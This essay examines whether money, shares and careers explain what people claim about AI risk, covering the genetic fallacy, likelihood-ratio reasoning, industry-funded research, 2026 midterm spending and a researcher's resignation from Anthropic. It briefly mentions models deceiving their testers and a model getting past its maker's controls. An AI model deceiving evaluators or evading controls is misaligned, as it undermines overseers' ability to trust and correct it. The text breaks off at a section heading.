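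Fortune's second question is harder for Andreessen to answer. He counts the people who would die because of delay but not the people who might die because of haste. He could leave out the second group if the chance of a disaster were close to zero, as he believes it is. But his opponents dispute this, so the accusation of murder gives them no new reason to agree with him.

### Shares

The charge of self-interest can apply even to people who have no philosophy. Suppose an engineer at an AI company owns $5 million of its shares. If AI kills everyone, she will die whether or not she owns them, so the shares affect only what she gets if things go well. They give her a reason to hope for good news about AI, and her neighbour, a dentist, doesn't have that reason. She may then check an alarming result more closely than a reassuring one. Her employer has a further reason not to look hard for serious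 flaws, because fixing one could take months, during which a rival would take the lead.

In the manifesto, Andreessen answers this charge by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the value it produces, while the rest goes to everyone else. If so, whatever is good for investors is about fifty times as good for the public, and their interests hardly conflict. But the figure doesn't measure harms, which are the subject of the charge. The companies that sold leaded petrol also kept only part of its value, but their product exposed other people's children to lead.

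A better reply is that investors' beliefs shape their investments as often as the reverse. People who think AI is safe and valuable buy shares in AI companies and take jobs at them, while people who think it is deadly tend to stay away. Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology certainly predates his AI investments. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile, quotes him saying in the 1990s that any kid with a computer could start a revolution. But he was selling a web browser at the time, so his optimism does not predate his financial interest in technology.

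In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) argued for halting work on the most advanced systems. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, replied that psychological pressures act on both sides, since people who want faster AI have a motive to play down the risks and people who want a pause have a motive to play down the benefits. Because the risks and the benefits are both large, he saw no compelling reason to think that one side must be much more biased. Sharpe conceded that his original wording wasn't quite accurate, but he maintained that the incentives not to think too hard about the dangers were very powerful, because the rewards of building AI are strong while the risks are diffuse, uncertain and perhaps distant.

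Barnett's argument shows that both sides have motives, but not that the motives are equally strong. A founder with a billion dollars in shares and a charity worker with a modest salary both have something to lose, but the pressures on them are unlikely to be equal. The charity worker may be under more pressure, because she could lose her job and most of her friends by changing her mind, while a billionaire has little use for another billion.

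Barnett acknowledged one difference between the sides that may matter more than bias. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 10 per cent and a hundred people estimate it honestly, but the evidence is so poor that their guesses range from 1 per cent to 30 per cent. The people with the lowest guesses are the most likely to start AI companies, so the people in charge of AI will underestimate the danger even though none of them engaged in motivated reasoning. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Barnett pointed out that it can also work the other way, because if the most worried people could stop AI for everyone, the highest guesses would determine the outcome.

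We should therefore expect optimists to run AI companies even if owning shares never affected anybody's judgement, so testing whether it does requires a more specific prediction. If shares distort judgement, a person's estimate of the danger should fall after she receives them and rise again after she sells, whereas it shouldn't change at either point if selection explains everything. Someone could also compare employees who joined the same company with similar views but received very different amounts of stock.

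Owning shares in an AI company clearly doesn't distort everyone's judgment. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic helped set off September's argument, had equity in the company and has pledged to donate it, according to Mowshowitz. But his case is limited evidence about the hundreds of people who kept their shares.

Creed and self-interest may predict different behaviour from Andreessen's firm. His manifesto names "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" among its enemies. Spider's Web, citing a New York Times count, reports that the firm and its founders are the largest disclosed donors of the current election cycle. It also cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials call the firm before they do anything that touches AI, and a former official's claim that the firm's chief lobbyist can in practice veto proposed rules. The White House denies this. If Andreessen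 means what he wrote, the firm should oppose favours for its own companies as readily as favours for their competitors, but if the manifesto is a cover for self-interest, it should oppose only the competitors' favours. Anyone with a record of the firm's lobbying could test these predictions.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

Neither charge quite fits the companies that both warn about AI and build it. The newsletter Obsolete notes that Altman and the heads of the other top laboratories regard extinction as a real possibility. It explains that they keep building because people inside the laboratories reason that otherwise someone else will do it "less responsibly, of course". Critics see this as a rationalisation, an argument that people found after deciding what they wanted to do. The argument needs at least four premises, and people's wishes could affect how they judge each one.

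| Premise | How a wish could affect it |
|---|---|
| Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever this company does | The company feels that its own choice makes no difference |
| The result will be safer if a careful company is in front | The company puts off deciding what it would do with a lead |
| This company is more careful than whoever would take its place | People judge their own intentions kindly |
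| By joining the race, the company doesn't make the others hurry too much | The effect is hard to measure and easy to assume away |

The software writer Borretti, in *On Inevitability*, attacks the first premise by asking how something inevitable can depend on so few companies in only two countries. He thinks the spread of nuclear weapons once looked more certain, since even Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland wanted them, yet none of the three has them today. Sharpe adds that societies have sometimes refused to deploy dangerous technologies. Borretti also says that AI companies have little political power to fight regulation, which is hard to believe after a year of enormous political donations. The laboratories can point out that China rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to a Rest of World story listed in Shapira's notes to *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.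 But China's rejection of an American executive's essay doesn't show that it would reject a treaty binding both countries.

The first premise can also come true because people believe it. In his exchange with Barnett, Sharpe imagined two people with a button. Both agree that pressing it has a 10 per cent chance of killing them both, and that if they survive, whoever pressed it gets $1 million. Each press makes the next one more dangerous, so if each expects the other to press, each has a reason to go first, while the risk is lowest. If the second press carries a 20 per cent risk and both end up pressing, they have a 28 per cent chance of dying (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), although neither misjudged the danger. A race to build AI could work the same way without any motivated reasoning.

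On the second premise, critics say Anthropic's plan amounts to handing power over to AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, thinks Anthropic has no plan. Amodei has replied to the critics at length. On the third premise, if every laboratory believes it is more careful than its rivals, some must be wrong. That is a reason to suspect bias somewhere in the industry, but not at any particular company.

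The fourth premise is the most vulnerable to wishful thinking, because a small error there can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent if a careful company stays out of the race. If it joins, it has a one-in-four chance of leading, which would cut the risk to 10 per cent. Joining then reduces the overall risk to 17.5 per cent, so the company is right to join. But if its arrival makes its rivals hurry, and the risk when one of them leads rises from 20 to 24 per cent, the overall risk is 20.5 per cent and the company should have stayed out. The break-even point for the rivals' risk is a little over 23 per cent. Nobody can measure such an effect to within three points, so a founder who wants to build can easily choose a number that justifies it. There is some historical reason to worry about this. OpenAI's founders were partly afraid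 of what Google would do with AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and each time the race gained a competitor.

None of this shows that the argument is wrong. But if a laboratory really builds AI only because others would build it worse, it should prefer strict rules that bind everyone, since these would remove its reason to race. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that a leak showed the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that was weaker than a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act. He found the episode troubling. Anthropic may have backed the weaker bill because it thought the bill could pass or because it wanted looser rules.

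The argument also implies that some discoveries should make a laboratory stop building, such as proof that its rivals would stop too, or that its own entry had sped them up. A laboratory could publish a list of such discoveries now. If it kept building after one of them was made, we would know that this argument had not been its reason.

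## The argument that motives should be left out

It would take years to find out whether shares or donations change what people believe about AI. Many logic textbooks suggest that the answer would be irrelevant, because whether advanced AI will kill people doesn't depend on what Dario Amodei or Eliezer Yudkowsky earns. On this view, readers should judge each camp's claims and ignore its motives.

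### Explaining an error before finding one

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a claim because of where it came from, not because of the reasons for it. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, treats it as a fallacy of relevance, since the origin of a claim may have no bearing on its truth. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), published on the Blog of the APA. German scientists were among the first to link smoking to cancer, and Hitler donated his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry brought up this history. But the history was irrelevant, because overwhelming evidence against smoking had nothing to do with the Nazis.

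In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), C. S. Lewis says that critics have to prove a man is mistaken before they look for the psychological causes of his mistake. He saw people skip the first step so often that he named the habit "Bulverism", after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who at five heard his mother tell his father that he only believed something about triangles because he was a man. Lewis imagines someone who has done his accounts and thinks he has plenty of money in the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check the figures. The man's wishes matter only if the figures are wrong, in which case they may help explain the mistake.

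Lewis accepted that beliefs have causes, and he thought a reason was a special kind of cause. A reader's comment on *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his complaint that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes. Jensen Huang came close to doing this when he said that people who build AI and predict disaster must have ulterior reasons.

### A charge that fits everyone

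The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a more practical objection in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). He says that anyone could accuse him of a conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, or of a liberal bias because he is a college-educated atheist Jew living near San Francisco. The same is true in the AI debate. A critic can say that an engineer at an AI company is protecting her shares if she calls its models safe, or advertising how powerful they are if she calls them dangerous. A critic who would have found a motive either way learns nothing about the models by finding one, because the likelihood ratio, in the terms used earlier, is 1.

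People also notice bias unevenly. Alexander describes a study in which supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video, which its makers had tried to keep neutral. Each group thought it favoured the other. Some of the biases that people think they see may not exist. He asks whether "anti-tech populism" is a real bias or another name for wanting to regulate technology companies.

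It can also be hard to say which of two people is more biased, because those with the most at stake often know the most. Alexander imagines King Edward debating a Jew about whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has far more to lose, but it would be outrageous to discount his arguments for that reason. An Anthropic engineer may own valuable shares and may have used models that nobody outside the company has seen. A reader who ignores her because of the shares misses what she knows about the models.

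### Bloor's symmetry principle

*SOCI 325*, a university course on the sociology of science, lists four rules that the sociologist David Bloor published in 1976 for studying how people come to believe things. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, treat true and false beliefs impartially, explain both by "the same types of cause", and apply these rules to sociology itself. Under the third rule, called the symmetry principle, historians should not explain a correct theory by the evidence and an incorrect one by the scientist's politics.

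Whether AI turns out to be deadly or harmless, the people who believed it was dangerous will have heard about the risk from friends, read about it on websites and taken paid jobs in the field. A sociologist could describe in detail how their belief spread through San Francisco without finding out whether the risk was real. Beliefs learned under social pressure can still be true. Most doctors learned that smoking causes cancer from teachers whose approval they needed.

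According to *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, sociologists of scientific knowledge widely accept the rules on impartiality and symmetry, and some think Bloor was too timid. But Bloor was telling sociologists how to explain beliefs, not how to decide which ones to hold. Causes of the same type can also differ in how well they lead people to the truth. A colleague who enjoys catching mistakes and a donor who stops funding a researcher when she reports good news are both social influences on her, but only the colleague is likely to make her more accurate. Under the symmetry principle, we can't infer that a belief is false from the fact that it has a social cause, but we can still ask whether that cause would have produced the belief even if the belief were false.

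### Argument and testimony

Lewis's example works only if we can see the accounts. Suppose the man asks to borrow £5,000, says he has plenty in the bank to repay it, but refuses to show the figures. Nobody can check the sum, so his wish for a loan is a good reason to doubt him.

Samuel Johnson distinguished argument from testimony at a party in May 1784. Sir James Johnston had said that he ignored the arguments of lawyers at the bar of the House of Commons because they were paid to speak. According to Boswell's *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, Johnson replied that "argument is argument" and that good arguments deserve attention whoever makes them, but that a listener might disregard testimony he knew had been bought. Johnson compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits just as hard if a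 child shoots it.

Yudkowsky, whose own motives are often questioned, makes a similar distinction in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, Arthur thinks a surprising claim about rocks is 90 per cent likely to be true when it comes from a famous geologist, but gives an equally surprising claim from a teenage delinquent only 10 per cent. This is sensible, since he has only their word. But once a speaker has set out the whole argument and Arthur has understood it, the speaker's authority gives him little further evidence. The same should apply to the speaker's motives.

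Most people have to rely on testimony about AI. Someone who reads that a company's unreleased model tried to deceive its testers can't repeat the test. Many arguments about AI also rely partly on testimony. Suppose a writer argues that today's models sometimes deceive their testers, that later models will be better at it, and that tests will therefore become less reliable. Any reader can check whether the conclusion follows, but few can check the first premise. Readers who can't follow a technical argument have to take it as testimony too.

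In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer. We can't examine all the positions it considers, but we trust its moves because we know how its program searches for them. Our trust depends on where the moves came from, and it would be odd to call that a fallacy.

Boudry goes further and thinks the idea of a genetic fallacy is itself flawed. He agrees that a belief's origin is irrelevant if we have strong independent evidence for the belief. If someone has the proof that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter that he was drunk when he learned it. But if a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and we then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, we stop taking the claim seriously, even though it might still be true.

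Forecasts of what AI will do are less certain than theorems about prime numbers, so Boudry's argument gives us some reason to care where the forecasts come from. But in his example, we know about the delusions from a clinical diagnosis, not from the oddity of the claim about the CIA. Nobody has a comparable diagnosis of Amodei or Huang. A critic who concludes that one of them must be deluded because his view seems strange is engaging in Bulverism.

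### What a motive does to the numbers

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model can get past its maker's controls, and then hears someone say that it can. How much she should change her estimate depends on how likely the speaker would be to say so if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

| Speaker | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability |
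|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Cautious tester | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 75% |

The campaigner's warning raises the listener's odds that the danger is real from 0.25 to only about 0.26, while the tester's raises them to 3. The campaigner is more likely than the tester to warn of a real danger, but her warning provides almost no evidence because she would probably have given it even if there were no danger.

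Her silence would be more informative. She stays silent 5 per cent of the time if the model is dangerous and 10 per cent if it is not, so the listener should halve the odds of danger, which lowers the probability to about 11 per cent. People learn most from a committed speaker when she doesn't say what they expected, which is why they give so much weight to statements against a speaker's own interest.

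Now suppose the campaigner is even more biased and would raise the alarm 95 per cent of the time whether or not the model was dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the listener's estimate stays at 20 per cent. She should lower it only if the campaigner was more likely to raise the alarm about a safe model than about a dangerous one.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, makes the same point without the numbers. An unreliable way of forming beliefs produces true and false ones more or less at random, while an anti-reliable way produces mostly false ones. Wishful thinking is unreliable, like a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. The toy is right about half the time, so anyone who always believed the opposite would do no better. Someone who decides that Anthropic warns of danger only to win favourable laws should therefore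 go back to whatever she thought before she heard from Anthropic, rather than conclude that AI is safe.

Klement also describes a kind of argument that can properly be answered by pointing to a motive. People sometimes argue that AI must be dangerous because so many of its builders are afraid of it. This assumes that the danger is the best explanation for their fear. A critic who replies that frightening talk also attracts investors is offering a different explanation, and if it is the better one, the argument fails. The critic has not committed the genetic fallacy, because the original argument was already about the origin of a belief. But the reply removes only one argument for the danger, and others may be sound.

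### Evidence that somebody chose

An argument can mislead even a reader who has checked every step, because the person who made it chose what to include. Suppose a kind of experiment gives an alarming result 80 per cent of the time if a model is dangerous and 40 per cent of the time if it is safe. A researcher runs three of these experiments and all three are alarming. Three alarming results are eight times as likely if the model is dangerous, since 0.8³ is eight times 0.4³. A listener who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the model was dangerous should now put the chance at 67 per cent.

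An advocate runs ten of the experiments instead, reports three that were alarming, and doesn't mention the other seven. She will almost always get at least three alarming results if the model is dangerous, but she will also get them 83 per cent of the time if it is safe. If she would have reported three whenever she got them, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and the listener should move to 23 per cent.

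Both listeners read three accurate reports of well-run experiments. Someone who repeated all three experiments would find nothing wrong with the advocate's work. A company could reassure its customers by picking out the less alarming results in the same way. The speaker's motive is relevant because it suggests what kind of result might be missing. A listener who could see all ten experiments could ignore the motive and count the results.

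### Why one side's critics may be worse

A whole debate can filter evidence in this way without anybody hiding anything. One sceptic of AI risk and critic of effective altruism blames this on what he calls motivation gaps. People who think AI may kill everyone have an obvious reason to spend their careers saying so, and they raise money, hire researchers and prepare answers to common objections. Most of those who think the risk is tiny work on something else.

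The sceptic compares this to religion. Christians who believe their neighbours' souls are in danger go door to door with leaflets. Very few atheists do, because most of them don't think it matters enough to spend the time. Someone who waited to hear both sides might get a polished case for God from polite visitors and a case against from an angry internet forum. He would learn which side cared more, but not whether God exists.

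The people who do bother to criticise AI safety often have some other motive, such as political hostility, personal dislike or the pleasure of mocking strange beliefs, and their articles tend to be ruder and less careful as a result. We would expect much the same sneering whether the risk from AI was large or small, so a student who looks for the best objections and finds mostly sneering has little reason to conclude that no good ones exist. If, to invent some figures again, the critics would look bad 90 per cent of the time when AI was dangerous and 80 per cent of the time when it wasn't, their looking bad should raise her estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous from 20 per cent to only 22.

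The gap doesn't show that the less motivated side is right. The people who worried that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer cared more than the people who didn't, and they were correct. Money can also close a gap in support of a false belief, as it did when fossil fuel companies funded doubts about climate change. The gap also doesn't show that the critics would write better articles if somebody paid them. One reader objected that careful work comes from people who already care about the truth, and that people lost money and standing by doing much of the early work on AI risk.

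The sceptic expected the gap between the two sides of the AI debate to narrow if regulation began to threaten companies' profits, since companies would then have a reason to fund the other side. Leading the Future raised tens of millions of dollars for this year's elections, which suggests that he was right about the money, but campaign advertisements are a poor substitute for a careful case against AI risk. He suggests asking how strong the weaker-looking side would seem if it had as many full-time advocates as the other, or paying people with no prior stake to study the question. Readers would find it hard to answer the hypothetical question honestly because they would have to imagine arguments that nobody has written.

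### When a motive counts

A speaker's motive is evidence about how far to trust a claim when the listener relies on the speaker's word, or on the speaker's choice of what to report, and the motive makes the speaker more likely to make the claim if it is false. The listener should then give the speaker's support less weight and move back towards what she believed before hearing it, but no further. If she can follow the argument and see all the relevant evidence, she can ignore the motive.

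Alexander accepts that it can be fair to bring up a bias when the listener doesn't know about it, when it can be measured, or when a less biased source can be found. A listener may not know, for instance, that a drug's manufacturer ran the only trial showing that the drug works. By these standards, "Amodei runs an AI company" is a weak objection, because everybody knows it. It would be more useful to know that a supposedly independent tester got most of its income from Anthropic, especially if another tester did not.

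A speaker's motives can be relevant to one claim and not to another. Huang argues that American chip restrictions would give Huawei a protected home market, and even an economist hostile to Nvidia can check this against sales figures and the history of other protected industries. If Huang relies on private knowledge of Huawei's plans, his interest in selling chips becomes relevant. It is also relevant for anyone who would take his word that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is also testimony if a listener has only the number.

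## Do money and careers explain what people claim?

Medical researchers have measured how much a funder's interest changes what studies report. Manufacturers pay for many trials of drugs and medical devices, while governments and charities pay for others, so researchers can compare the two groups. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) wrote *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. They collected 75 papers that had made this comparison and pooled those with usable figures. Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 other studies reported that a drug worked, we would expect about 76 of every 100 manufacturers' studies to do so. The reviewers rated the evidence for the 1.27 figure as moderate and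 for the 1.34 figure as low.

Checking a sponsored study's methods would not usually reveal the problem. Sponsored studies had about as many of the standard faults as independent ones, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug. The reviewers conclude that the standard checks miss the source of the bias. A company might, for example, test its drug against a weak competitor. It might also pay mostly for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case part of the gap isn't bias. But funding promising drugs doesn't explain another finding, from six of the papers, that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. Researchers have more freedom when they write a conclusion than when they count patients, so Kunda would expect their wishes to influence the conclusion more.

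*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with some industry funding. Of the trials that industry paid for alone, 92 per cent favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 per cent of those where it shared the cost. The odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high in the first group, which can make the effect sound larger than it is. A reader should give a sponsored trial somewhat less weight, but should not ignore it.

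### Company money in AI research

Nobody seems to have done the same for claims about AI risk. Researchers have counted the connections between companies and AI research, but they haven't shown that these change the conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. About 28 per cent had at least one author who worked for a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. The study counts every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but leaves open whether it affects the findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that companies funded about 10 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, and that other researchers cited those papers unusually often. The citations show that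 companies have influence in the field, but not that the papers they fund are biased.

Research on social media is a closer comparison because it also concerns harms that a company's product might cause. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals for ties to industry. Almost half had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, and most of those papers didn't disclose them. Papers with industry ties were especially common in research on how users share false news and scarce in research on how the platforms work. The companies would prefer research on users' mistakes to research on the platforms' designs. But the study can't show that company money caused this pattern, and every paper about users could be correct.

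A funder can slant a field without changing anyone's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) uses the term "industrial selection" for companies' practice of funding scientists who already hold views that suit them. The scientists remain honest, but those with convenient views can publish more because they have more funding. A charity that gives grants only to people who already fear AI would have the same effect in the other direction.

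If working for a company made researchers play down the risk of extinction from AI, those in industry should give lower estimates than those in universities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which the median estimate was 5 per cent for both groups. Researchers in industry were a little more hopeful about the benefits. Their median probability of an "extremely good" outcome from human-level AI was 12.75 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for academics. The comparison is rough, but it counts against a large effect of employment on estimates of extinction. It can't rule out a small one, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and some academics also depend on company money.

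### Who has money at stake

Donors pay for much of the work on AI safety, and some of them have ties to AI companies. Texas Public Radio reports that Holden Karnofsky, who founded Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders and Dario Amodei's sister. Coefficient Giving funds work on AI and other causes popular with effective altruists. The Dossier reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to groups that warn about AI, invested early in Anthropic.

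These ties give more reason to doubt how safety groups treat Anthropic than to doubt their belief that AI is dangerous. A researcher who depends on Coefficient Giving's grants might hesitate to attack Anthropic, where Coefficient Giving's founder works. But the movement as a whole hasn't held back, since the Center for AI Safety organised November's statement against Anthropic. A fairer test would compare what groups say about Anthropic with how much of their income comes from donors connected to it.

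Most of the money on the acceleration side comes from investors. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm holds a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Staff at the AI companies also own shares, and Anthropic's share sale made hundreds of them rich. Many of the people with the largest fortunes in AI say it could kill everyone, which complicates the usual story about the two camps.

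Readers often don't learn about these interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article by 17 researchers who wanted lawmakers to wait for better evidence before passing strict rules. Five of the researchers had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI businesses. A senator relying on the group's judgement would want to know about those ties.

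### The 2026 midterms

Both camps spent heavily on November's congressional elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, while Public First wanted stricter rules. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, except for the donations, which come from Gage.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million |
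| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The totals depend on what people count. Using federal filings, Gage counts $27.9 million for the acceleration side and $44.4 million for the safety and populist committees combined. The donors also gave to other political causes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions for the whole election cycle at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, mostly to help Republicans.

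The money on the safety side is harder to trace. Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The Los Angeles Times reports that some of its other donors are anonymous. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that Anthropic's first $20 million could legally pay only for education and public awareness, and that nobody had disclosed who was funding the network's election spending. Hiding donors weakens the movement's position when it asks AI companies to be open about their risks.

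The fiercest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. One candidate, the state legislator Bores, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report incidents promptly. He lost by 39 per cent to 35, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, although Public First had spent nearly twice as much as its opponents.

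Leading the Future has a better record than Public First in the table, but many of its winners ran in safe seats. Gage reports that the group lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Public First's Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost. In a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, a candidate's party probably mattered more than either group's money.

Politicians didn't always take the positions their donors may have wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's race for governor, but he then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Money can still buy access, and the donors may have chosen both men for other reasons.

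### What spending can prove

Political spending proves that a donor is engaged in advocacy. Many of the advertisements contained barely any argument. The Los Angeles Times found that most didn't mention AI, and that one aimed at Bores cited a donation from the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried.

The spending doesn't show that the donors are insincere. An investor has good reason to spend $25 million opposing politicians who might delay AI, whether he believes it will cure cancer or only wants his shares to rise. Likewise, a company that fears AI and a company that wants rules to hamper its competitors would both give to Public First.

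A very costly donation could be better evidence of sincerity, because a cynic would stop giving once he expected to spend more than he could gain. Anthropic's $40 million was only about two days' revenue at the company's October 2025 rate, so even a small chance of favourable laws might have made it a worthwhile investment for a cynic.

The behaviour of OpenAI's staff is more informative. NDTV Profit reports that after Bores lost, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million because so many employees objected. The two largest donors to Dream NYC, a committee that supported Bores, work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI. If OpenAI's employees cared only about their shares, we would expect them to welcome Brockman's attempts to keep regulation light. Some may have objected because the publicity embarrassed them or because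 they disliked his politics, but those aren't financial motives either.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts had 173 million views by late September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026).

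If Coxon had been acting out of financial self-interest, he would have stayed and kept quiet, at least until after the share sale. Accounts differ on what he gave up. Mowshowitz says that Coxon had equity and promised to donate it. An investment newsletter, Reletter's *Midas Letter*, says that he left two months before he could have exercised any of his options. If either is right, he wasn't trying to get rich from Anthropic's shares.

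He may have wanted recognition rather than money. Few people had heard of the 27-year-old researcher, and in a day he became one of the industry's most famous critics. The Dossier emphasises how briefly he had worked at Anthropic, and somebody with a short career there has less to lose by leaving. His resignation is therefore strong evidence against a financial motive but weak evidence against a wish for recognition. It also doesn't show how typical he is, because a few of the thousands of people at AI companies will probably resign in protest whether or not the danger is real.

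Other employees have acted on similar views. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too quickly, Mowshowitz reports. He said he had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues. In July, two months before Coxon left, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter that endorsed developing ways to control the pace of the most advanced AI, according to Johnston. Signing a letter with 1,000 others is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so each signature is weaker evidence of sincere concern than O'Callahan's departure. But the letter makes it hard to argue that Coxon invented the worry to get attention.

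### Amodei's essay and the share sale

Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for outside monitors, government action and eventually an international agreement including China. Anthropic's shares began trading about two months later. Critics said the alarm was marketing, and The Dossier accused Amodei of trying to build a cartel.

Self-interest could explain either reassurance or alarm. Calling for a slowdown threatens the growth investors hope for, but warning that a product is powerful also advertises the product. The Dossier treats it as suspicious that Amodei agreed with Coxon instead of condemning him. If he had condemned Coxon, critics could have accused him of silencing a whistleblower to protect the share sale.

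The explanation may also be more mundane. Companies normally disclose serious risks before they sell shares, partly because investors can sue over hidden risks. That could explain a warning in a prospectus, but it wouldn't require a public essay asking the whole industry to slow down. Amodei may also have wanted to keep his staff, since an executive whose employees are resigning in protest has a reason to show that he agrees with them.

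Mowshowitz offers a better argument against the marketing charge. He says AI companies discourage their current employees from talking about extinction, mainly through cultural pressure, and that Anthropic's employees sometimes lack permission. Palisade Research, which published interviews on the subject, spoke mostly to people who had already left. If the companies thought fear helped them sell, he argues, they wouldn't discourage employees who were willing to spread it for free. This is fair evidence against a crude publicity campaign, but companies often want to control a message even when they want people to hear it. A calm essay by the chief executive is less likely to hurt the share price than a television interview with a frightened engineer.

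Competitors' reactions give the cartel theory mixed support. Sam Altman soon agreed with Amodei, which The Dossier takes as evidence that the two men want a duopoly. Leading companies could benefit if everyone slowed down together. But Johnston reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the idea, and a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI would leave his company out.

Now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, researchers could test part of the charge that its warnings are marketing. Over the next few years, they could check whether the shares rise or fall against those of other technology firms immediately after each warning. If investors consistently marked the shares down, the warnings would be hard to explain as advertising. A rise would show that the warnings benefit the company financially, but not that it issues them for that reason.

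### Who organised the backlash

Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets that attacked people who warn about AI, and sorted them into nine kinds. Some called effective altruism a doomer cult. Others linked AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised METR, the non-profit that tests AI models. Every kind became much more common after Coxon's resignation. Johnston attributes much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm and other groups that oppose regulation.

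Johnston is an advocate himself. According to his profile on the funding site Manifund, he founded The Midas Project, which scrutinises AI companies, and had looked for grants to expand it. His cause would benefit if readers came to believe that industry was behind the attacks on AI safety.

If self-interest shapes what people claim, companies and investors who stood to lose from a slowdown should have attacked the people calling for one, and many did. But the sharp rise in attacks doesn't show that anybody organised them, because a resignation that millions of people read about would set off a burst of angry posts even if the critics had never spoken to each other. Johnston found the accounts he studied by searching for people who were pushing these arguments, so we can't tell from his data what share of all criticism came from the industry. He acknowledges that some of the busiest critics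 had no known ties to it, and that a few on the left dismissed the warnings as industry hype.

To show coordination, he would need evidence such as payments, shared drafts or the same unusual wording in posts published at the same time. It would also help to apply the same mapping to the accounts that spread Coxon's posts, because Johnston says the accusation of running an influence campaign fits the accusers as well as their targets. Safety groups also have donors and publicists, and we don't know whether those accounts would look any less connected.

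### Positions that moved

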